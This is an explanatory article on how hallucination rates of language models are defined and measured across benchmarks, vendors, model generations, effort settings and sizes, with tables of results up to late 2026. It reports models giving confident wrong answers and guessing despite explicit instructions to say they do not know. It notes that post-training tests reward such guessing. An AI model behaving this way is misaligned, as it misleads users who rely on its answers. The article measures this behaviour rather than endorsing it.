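# Why hallucination rates differ across model families and distilled variants

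## What does a hallucination rate measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and all of them sometimes hallucinate, which means they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

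How often this happens varies widely between vendors' models, and also within a model family, meaning the models that one vendor releases under one name in several sizes and generations. Vendors and testing companies publish "hallucination rates" so that people can compare models, but at least three different fractions go by that name. For one set of answers from one OpenAI model, these fractions were 26%, 54% and 33%.

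### Answering from memory and answering from a document

A model must answer a closed-book question from what it learned in training, without search or documents. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short closed-book questions, each with a single indisputable answer. The question writers selected questions adversarially, keeping one only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, and a model that confidently names anyone else has hallucinated.

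In a grounded task, such as summarising a supplied document, the document must support every statement in the answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, even though the Games were held in Paris.

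Developers who test for both kinds of failure use separate tests. The evaluation suite in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of existing models, includes SimpleQA Verified for closed-book questions and FACTS Grounding for grounded tasks. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, selected 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA after finding incorrect reference answers, among other faults. FACTS Grounding has 860 items in which the model writes a long response from supplied material in fields such as medicine, law and finance. A good result on one test is weak evidence about the other, because a grounded task tests whether the model sticks to the facts it is given, while a closed-book question tests whether it knows the fact and what it does when it doesn't.

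Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly. Outside grounded tasks, they call an output a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and they treat its truth as a separate question of "factuality". Suppose someone asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and its training data end in September 2023. If it answers Tokyo, it is wrong, but by their definition it has not hallucinated, because the answer matches its data. The distinction makes sense but is hard to apply, because vendors seldom publish their training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. The distinction matters less for SimpleQA, because its question writers ruled out answers that change over time and required every question to be answerable as of the end of 2023.

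### Three outcomes, three fractions

When a question has one right answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong, or abstain, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. The shares of all questions with these outcomes are the model's accuracy (C), overall error rate (W) and abstention rate (A), so C + W + A = 1.

Grading thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so testers use a judge model. This is a language model that compares each answer with the reference answer and assigns a grade. Wei and colleagues used a ChatGPT model, checked 300 of its grades by hand and disagreed with two. The grading rules are strict about hedging. For example, Wout Weghorst is the correct answer to a SimpleQA-style question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as wrong.

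From C, W and A come the three fractions:

- W, the errors as a share of all questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives this figure for SimpleQA under the heading "hallucination rate".
- W / (C + W), the errors as a share of the questions that the model answered. Wei and colleagues report the other side of it, which they call "correct given attempted".
- g = W / (W + A), the errors as a share of the questions that the model did not get right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, call this one "hallucination rate" in the closed-book test they built for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. "Guessing rate" is a plainer name, because g measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

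Jackson and colleagues also use a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference is "24.8". They include these with the abstentions in the denominator of g, so on their test A includes some answers that are nearly right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two small models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The table gives all three fractions for both as percentages, and adds the larger gpt-5-thinking from the system card. The abstention rate for gpt-5-thinking is 100% minus its percentages of right and wrong answers.

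| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 22 | 24 | 55 |
| Wrong (W) | 26 | 75 | 40 |
| Abstained (A) | 52 | 1 | 5 |
| W / (C + W) | 54 | 76 | 42 |
| g = W / (W + A) | 33 | 99 | 89 |

Of the two small models, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%), so a leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank it higher. But o4-mini also makes almost three times as many errors. It attempts 99 of every 100 questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini attempts 48. If both models knew the same facts, o4-mini's 51 extra attempts would have produced two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

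o4-mini is the worse of that pair by all three fractions, but which of gpt-5-thinking and its mini version hallucinates less depends on the denominator. The mini version hallucinates less by W (26% against 40%) and much less by g (33% against 89%). By W / (C + W) it hallucinates more, since 54% of the answers it gives are wrong, against 42% for the larger model.

The choice depends on what one wants to know. Someone who sees only a model's answers and must decide whether to believe them needs W / (C + W). W suits someone counting the false answers that a fixed set of questions will produce. g matters most where abstaining does little harm, as in a system that sends every unanswered question to a search engine. But g's denominator contains different questions for different models, because a strong model misses mostly hard questions while a weak model also misses many easy ones.

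Elsewhere, the GPT-5 System Card uses "hallucination rate" to mean the percentage of factual claims in long responses that contain an error. Vectara, a company that ranks models on summarising supplied articles, computes its rate only over the articles that a model properly summarised. Like W / (C + W), this rate leaves out the cases a model doesn't answer, so Vectara publishes an "answer rate" next to it, because a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing the difficult articles.

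SimpleQA percentages also can't be used to predict how often a model will give false answers in ordinary use, such as when someone asks about a recipe or a train connection. An error rate of 75% applies only to questions that people selected because OpenAI's models had failed them. The percentages can still be used to compare models.

### Scores that combine right and wrong answers

Accuracy alone favours the model that always answers, so testers have looked for a single number that also penalises errors. Jackson and colleagues use the Omniscience Index, which is C minus W, times 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Applied to the SimpleQA figures above, the formula gives −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, −51 for o4-mini and 15 for gpt-5-thinking. Artificial Analysis renamed the index the "Net Score" in October 2026, when version 1.1 of the test came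 out. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two versions, because the new one halved the set to 3,000 questions and removed those that had become too easy.

The index is a special case of a scoring rule that Wei and colleagues discuss, which gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty of p points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, an answer is worth giving when its chance of being right exceeds p / (1 + p). That threshold is 50% when p = 1, as in the index, and 90% when p = 9. The index's weakness is that a model that abstained from every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

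Wei and colleagues report an F-score, the harmonic mean of C and C / (C + W), and SimpleQA Verified does the same. The formula simplifies to 2C / (1 + C + W), which gives 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, so the F-score ranks this pair correctly. It still rewards a good deal of guessing, because an additional answer raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model at 30% therefore gains from any answer with more than a 15% chance of being right.

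### Separating knowledge from guessing

A single number, however well chosen, mixes two things: how many facts a model has, and what it does when it lacks one. A short piece of algebra pulls them apart. Since the three shares add up to one, W + A equals 1 − C, so the denominator of g is simply the share of questions that the model did not get right. Multiplying through gives

W = (1 − C) × g

The overall error rate, W, is the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly, multiplied by the share of those on which it guessed instead of abstaining. A model can lower W by answering more questions correctly, which reduces the first factor, or by abstaining on more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, which reduces the second.

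The first factor is nearly the same for the two small OpenAI models, at 0.76 for o4-mini and 0.78 for its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the whole gap in their error rates comes from guessing. If o4-mini had kept its accuracy but guessed at gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate, its error rate would have been 0.76 × 0.33, or about 25%, instead of 75%. Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, gpt-5-thinking misses far fewer questions (45% against 78%) but guesses on a far larger share of those it misses, so the two factors have opposite effects on its error rate.

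The identity can also be used to catch misreadings, which are easy to make when a published "hallucination rate" is really g. The news article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These add up to 142%, so they can't both be shares of all answers. If 88% is g, then W is 0.46 × 0.88, or about 40%, and C minus W is between 13 and 14 points, in line with the index of 13 in the same article. For Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate, the same method gives 33% errors and an index of 10, which also matches the reported index.

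The error rate and g can also be calculated from a model's accuracy and Net Score. The leading model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum-effort setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score of 67. Its error rate must therefore be about 12%, and its g about 57%. It gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but this lowers its score only slightly because there are so few of them.

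The separation is imperfect. A lucky guess counts towards C, so accuracy slightly favors a model that always answers. A model that often declines to answer may also withhold some answers that it would have got right. On questions like SimpleQA's, lucky guesses probably have a small effect, because blind guesses at names and dates seldom succeed. A guess at a birthday, for example, has one chance in 365 of being right.

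### Where the facts and the habits come from

Accuracy and guessing rate can come from different stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of general text and picks up most of its facts. Some facts are much harder to learn than others. OpenAI gives the example of a pet's birthday, which, unlike spelling, follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

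Mid-training continues the process on a smaller, curated mix of text. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to shape behaviour, including whether the model answers or abstains when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers optimise for at this stage mostly reward guessing.

Developers train many small models partly by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word), or it may train only on text that the teacher wrote. A student could in principle learn to answer as readily as its teacher does without learning the facts behind the teacher's answers, which would give it a low C and a high g.

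## How far apart are the vendors, and do the gaps last?

The gaps between vendors are wide but recent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 guessing rates on AA-Omniscience, the company's closed-book test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it did not get right, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each guessed on 50%. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed more than three times as often as the best of those three.

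### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues built the first version from 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages, and people who work in them increasingly use language models.

A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 turned facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources into questions with short, exact answers, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the answer depends on one particular page. Jackson and colleagues also tried every question on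 models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard. In one example, the model must name the county of a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. As with SimpleQA, error rates on such questions don't carry over to everyday use.

The instructions tell models to give only the answer and to say if they do not know it, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. A high g on this test therefore means a model guesses despite an explicit instruction not to.

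The paper's judge model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three alternatives, including GPT-5. The grading rules are strict about precision. An answer of "1.5" counts as wrong when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. The rules are lenient when a model admits doubt. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the judge records an abstention, even though Ginet is the right answer. A model that names Goldman without hedging is marked wrong, so g partly measures how a model words its uncertainty.

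The models that wrote the questions and judged the answers therefore came from two of the vendors being compared. Jackson and colleagues accept that GPT-5's wording could bias the results of OpenAI's own models. Bias in the judging probably doesn't explain Google's recent results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a very high guessing rate at launch under the same judge. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not hold for other languages.

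Each published score comes from a single run. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the index had a standard deviation below 0.005. The index presumably runs from −1 to 1, so that would be less than half a point on the published scale. Figures for the same model have drifted more than that over time. For example, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% in the paper and 41% on the leaderboard in March 2026. Differences of two or three points between models therefore deserve little attention.

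### What changed in version 1.1

Version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, barely changed some models' guessing rates but changed others substantially. GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on the new one four weeks later. Argon's index score also rose from 42 to 46, although Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 because it removed saturated questions.

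Removing easy questions is a poor explanation for Argon's fall, because the denominator of g excludes questions the model answers correctly, so removing them leaves g unchanged. Argon's accuracy also barely moved, from 50% to 48%, which suggests the new set is about as hard for this model as the old one. Something else must have changed, perhaps the quality of the reference answers, the grading or the model itself. Whatever the cause, Argon's figures support the company's warning against comparing scores across versions.

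Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes a small sample. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. If vendors had trained on the published questions, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

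The company also changed how the test counts towards its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists accuracy and 1 − g as separate components, with weights of 10% and 5%. A vendor can therefore rise in the ranking by making its model guess less, even if the model learns no new facts.

### The gap in late 2026

The table shows results for four leading models on version 1.1. All figures are percentages except the Net Score. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 date from early December and the others from October. Values marked "~" are calculated from the published ones using W = (1 − C) × g and the definition of the Net Score.

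| Model and effort setting | Correct (C) | Wrong (W) | g | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | ~12 | ~57 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | ~5 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~65 | ~17 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | ~2 | 4 | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra's rate of 50% on version 1.1 is comparable to those of the two Claude models. On the older version, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and an index of 43.

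Out of 3,000 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gives roughly 520 false answers and Gemini 4 Argon about 60. But Opus 5.5 also gives about 500 more right answers than Argon, so the two have nearly the same Net Score.

The best of these models depends on how much harm a false answer does. The Net Score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer. If a wrong answer instead cancels three, Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2, and if it cancels more than about four, Argon scores higher than both. Fable 5.2 is the obvious choice for a lawyer who checks every citation anyway, but the two Gemini models look better for a system that passes answers on unchecked.

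A small part of Fable's measured guessing rate may come from a different model. Anthropic's safety filters pass some questions to another Anthropic model, and Artificial Analysis tests Fable with this fallback switched on. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the first version, Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. The three lowest guessing rates on the December leaderboard belong to the two Gemini models and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model at 8%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate must be at least 8%. The same is true of recent open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The most recent detailed figures for the leading open-weight families are from March 2026. Most of those rates were high, at 82% for DeepSeek V3.2, 89% for the largest Qwen3.5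 model and 65% for Kimi K2.5, but GLM-5's was 34%.

### From one generation to the next

The next table follows seven vendors on the original 6,000 questions, usually at the highest effort setting on the leaderboard. Most figures come from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard. Those for Claude Opus 4.1 come from their paper, and the rate for GPT-5.5 is calculated from its accuracy of 57% and index of 20 in their April edition. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and those for the two Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

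| Vendor | Models, oldest first | g (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon | 87, 91, 50, 15 | 39, 56, 55, 50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra | 82, 51, 80, 86, 92, 51 | 41, 38, 44, 57, 59, 63 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 48, 60, 61, 64, 73 | 36, 46, 46, 65, 67 |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3.1, V3.2 | 90, 80, 82 | 31, 29, 33 |
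| Z AI | GLM-4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 5 | 67, 95, 90, 34 | 25, 27, 29, 27 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 | 74, 72, 65 | 27, 30, 34 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B, its 2507 update, Qwen3.5 397B | 77, 89, 89 | 18, 23, 31 |

Google's step from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is the clearest case. Accuracy stayed within a point, so the two models missed about the same number of questions, but the guessing rate fell from 91% to 50%. This cut the overall error rate from 40% to 22% and raised the index from 16 to 33. The next model, Argon, guessed far less than 3.1 Pro, but its accuracy also fell by five percentage points. Some of that drop may come from questions it could have answered correctly but declined to answer.

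OpenAI's hallucination rates have risen and fallen between releases. GPT-5.1 guessed much less than GPT-5, GPT-5.2 returned to the old level, and by GPT-5.6 Sol the rate had reached 92%. GPT-6 Astra then brought it down to 51% without losing accuracy, which rose by four points. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model released the same month, had a similar rate of 54%.

Anthropic's rates rose instead. When the index launched, its three models had the lowest rates, with Claude 4.5 Haiku at 26% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 at 48%. Its flagships have guessed more with each generation since, up to 73% for Fable 5.1. They still give fewer wrong answers, on about 24% of all questions for Fable 5.1 against 31% for Opus 4.1, because they answer many more correctly. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the extra guessing offset the gain in accuracy, so the index score stayed level. The rates for Opus 5.5 and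 Fable 5.2 on version 1.1 are lower than Fable 5.1's, but because the questions changed, it is impossible to say whether Anthropic has reversed the trend.

Some open-weight vendors have changed just as abruptly. GLM-5 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GLM-4.7, but its index was about 2, compared with −35, because it guessed on 34% of the questions it missed, while GLM-4.7 guessed on 90%. In contrast, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's guessing rates stayed near or above 80% throughout.

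Of the 21 steps between neighbouring models in the table, seven changed the guessing rate by more than 25 points, and the other fourteen changed it by 12 points or less. Most new models therefore guess about as often as their predecessors, but now and then one guesses much more or much less often. One would expect this pattern if developers usually reuse their training recipe and occasionally change the part that governs abstention, although the leaderboard doesn't show what they changed.

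Rates also change between versions of a single model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash originally guessed on 91% of the questions it missed. After an update in February 2026, it guessed on 48%, and its accuracy fell from 25% to 20%. xAI's Grok 4.20 had a rate of 22% in one version and 17% in the next, the lowest on the leaderboard that April. Grok 3, an earlier xAI model, had a rate of 85%. A vendor is unlikely to repeat all of pretraining to update an existing model, so later training is the more likely cause of the drops between versions.

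A vendor's guessing rate is a poor guide to its future models. Someone who chose a vendor for its low rate in November 2025 would have picked Anthropic and avoided Google. By September 2026, on the same version of the test, Google's newest flagship guessed on 15% of the questions it missed, while Anthropic's guessed on 73%.

General ability doesn't predict guessing rates any better. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which ranks well below the frontier on most tests, had one of the lower guessing rates at 51%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index of the time but had a guessing rate of 91% on the March leaderboard.

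### One model at several effort settings

Many current models can reason before they answer, which means that they first write out working that the user may not see. Vendors let users choose how much of this a model does, under names such as "low", "high" and "max", and Artificial Analysis tests some models at several settings. These are examples from Jackson and colleagues' March leaderboard:

| Model | Effort setting | Accuracy (%) | g (%) |
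|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 28 | 86 |
| | low | 37 | 76 |
| | medium | 39 | 80 |
| | high | 41 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | no reasoning | 29 | 90 |
| | high | 38 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | no reasoning | 29 | 61 |
| | medium | 38 | 61 |
| | xhigh | 44 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low | 47 | 85 |
| | high | 56 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no reasoning | 45 | 76 |
| | max | 46 | 61 |

Accuracy rises with effort in every case, though only slightly for Claude Opus 4.6. The guessing rate doesn't change consistently. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 much more likely to abstain, while more effort made Gemini 3 Pro guess more. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose six points from medium to xhigh effort, but its overall error rate also rose, from 38% to 45%, so its index hardly changed.

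Part of the rise and fall in OpenAI's rates therefore comes from the choice of effort setting. The rate appears to rise 29 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 because the comparison is between GPT-5.1 at "high" and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". At medium effort, GPT-5.2's rate was 61%, only ten points above GPT-5.1's.

Effort still matters for the newest models. Gemini 4 Carbon has a guessing rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, and the medium rate matches Argon's. Effort had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's overall score. The model had an index of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in September, and Artificial Analysis reported 43 at max.

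Headline figures usually describe the highest effort setting, which is slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists medium as that model's default, so users who keep the default may see a guessing rate different from the published 50%. GPT-5.1's rate varied by as much as 39 points between settings, so a guessing rate reported without its effort setting is weak evidence about the vendor.

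### Leaders by domain

The ranking of vendors also depends on the subject. In the benchmark paper, which covered 36 models, three vendors shared the lead across the six domains:

| Domain | Model with the highest index |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Software engineering | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

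The shifts were larger further down the list. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first overall because it had a low guessing rate, while Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 relied more on accuracy. The leads were small. Opus 4.1 had an overall index of only 4.8, and just two other models scored above zero, so modest differences in a domain could change the order. All three leaders now have successors, so the domain results from late 2025 are a poor guide to choosing between current models. Jackson and colleagues published 600 questions with the paper, but they consider that sample too small for results by domain, so a company can't use it to test models on its own field.

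## Do larger models hallucinate less?

Larger models answer more factual questions correctly, but they don't consistently abstain more often when they don't know the answer. In the identity W = (1 − C) × g, a model's size largely determines C but doesn't determine g. Size here means the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, which ranges from under a billion to over a trillion.

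### Why facts take up space

A town's founding year, like a person's birthday, follows no pattern a model could use to infer it. To answer that Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, a model must have stored that year, and it must store every other town's year separately.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much model capacity such facts take up. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They then trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people and calculated how many bits of information each model stored, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and a university drawn from 300 carries about 8. The city where a person works adds almost nothing because it is always the city of the employer's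 headquarters, which a model has to learn only once per employer.

After enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one birth date takes up roughly eight parameters. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues reached by a different method. Under either estimate, a model's capacity grows in proportion to its size.

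Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, storing 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Models of that size still fail most obscure questions, possibly because they don't reach that capacity in practice. In the experiments, models stored 2 bits per parameter only for facts that appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, although putting a label in front of the useful text cut the loss to a factor of 2. Two vendors can therefore train equally large models that store very different amounts of knowledge. Compressing a trained model to 4 bits per parameter, which makes it cheaper to run, also reduced its capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per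 parameter.

Size and repetition also matter outside controlled experiments. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references. A model's size and the frequency of the topic in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families. The difference suggests that families also vary in something else that affects recall, such as data quality or post-training.

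### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, studied the link between model size and knowledge with a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes, which he released in April 2026 and has since revised. Of its 1,400 questions, 557 come from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and 345 ask about computer scientists. GPT-5 wrote another 401, mostly easy ones, and the rest are handmade.

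Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly. He dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, since these were often ambiguous.

| Tier | Smallest reference model to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
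| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1,000B) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

The "B" in these names stands for billions of parameters. Li then took 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line through their results:

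accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Accuracy here is the average of the seven tier scores. The fitted line rises from 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 72% for one with a trillion. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and every doubling adds about 5. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among these models (R² = 0.91).

The 16-point gain depends on the mix of questions. In tier 4, a tenfold increase in size adds about 30 points. It adds only 7 in tier 1, where nearly all models succeed, and 2 in tier 7, where nearly all fail. Size will therefore look unimportant on a test that is very easy or very hard for the models.

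Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which split much of their network into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters every time. Qwen 3 235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which only 22 billion are active for each token. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which a model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time, yet a dense model of the same total size had only 1.3 times its capacity. A model can therefore store many facts while using little compute per token.

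In the first version of the study, R² was 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this gap overstated the advantage of total parameters, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and a narrow range lowers R². Estimates of a model's size in that version were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

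Li also found that, across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). The upper end of that interval is a gain of about 4 points a year, slightly less than a model gains from doubling in size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. New small models are thus far better at reasoning than old ones but hardly better at recalling obscure facts.

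### Objections to the probes

Despite its R² of 0.91, Li's fit gives only a rough estimate of a model's size from its accuracy. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to 3.2 times the estimate. On the fitted line, a 3.2-fold difference in size corresponds to 8 points of accuracy, so models of equal size can still score noticeably differently.

Li also left some models out of the 93 because they refused abnormally often or because post-training had damaged their performance. In his analysis of 100 models, size alone gives an R² of 0.81, so the exclusions probably account for part of the tight fit.

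The test counts refusals as missing knowledge. Hermes 3 405B scores 46%, about the same as Gemma 3 27B, which is 15 times smaller. But Hermes abstains on over 90% of the questions in the three hardest tiers, so its score is a poor measure of the knowledge it has stored. Refusals also affect comparisons between generations, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, which refuses more often.

Another objection is that Li scored the same models he used to define the tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 94% of tier 6 and 11% of tier 7, largely because its own right and wrong answers determined which questions went into each tier. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of his size estimates for this reason. The other five reference models are among the 93, but predicting each model from a line fitted to the other 92 barely lowers the R². Four of the six reference models also belong to Alibaba's Qwen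 family, so the tiers may partly reflect Alibaba's training data.

The most serious criticism concerned the first version, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores fell below zero on the hard tiers. Li wrote that he kept these negative scores, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that his code replaced them with zeros. This raised the small models' averages and flattened the line relating accuracy to model size, so high accuracy seemed to require an enormous model. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, who often shared a name with someone else. After both corrections, the estimated size of GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

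Li replied that he had used AI agents to produce the study in about four days, without any review, and that "no single point estimate is honest". His revision drops the penalty, removes 89 faulty questions and estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

The estimates for commercial models therefore deserve little trust. The relationship between size and accuracy is much more reliable among open-weight models, because their sizes are public and accuracy rises with size under every scoring rule that either side tried. Sturb and LawrenceC also found that the lack of progress over time persisted after they adjusted for vendor and family and removed the open-weight reference models.

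### Recognising a subject and knowing its details

Most of Li's questions are about a single fact. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words on random Wikidata subjects. Each overview had to include three particular facts, which for the actor Robin Williams were his occupation, place of birth and children.

An automated check compares the answer with a reference description. If the two differ too much, it records an entity error, meaning the model did not recognise the subject and wrote about something else. The entity error rate excludes abstentions. If the answer passes, the check looks for the three facts and records a detail error for each one that is wrong or missing. The detail error rate includes omissions, which are not hallucinations. The checks agreed with human judgement 79% of the time on entities and 88% on facts, so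 small differences between models mean little.

Robertson and colleagues report that entity errors fall from 55% in small models to 12% in large ones, while detail errors fall by only about 25 points. But their comparison sets five open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters against large commercial models of undisclosed size. The published fall in detail errors matches the average for six flagships: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 3 and Grok 4. The contrast therefore mixes size with vendor, training data and post-training. Their results for individual models allow fairer comparisons:

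| Models | Entity errors (%) | Detail errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, 8–32B | 55 | 52 |
| Seven open-weight models, 235B or more | 22 | 35 |
| Six commercial flagships | 12 | 27 |
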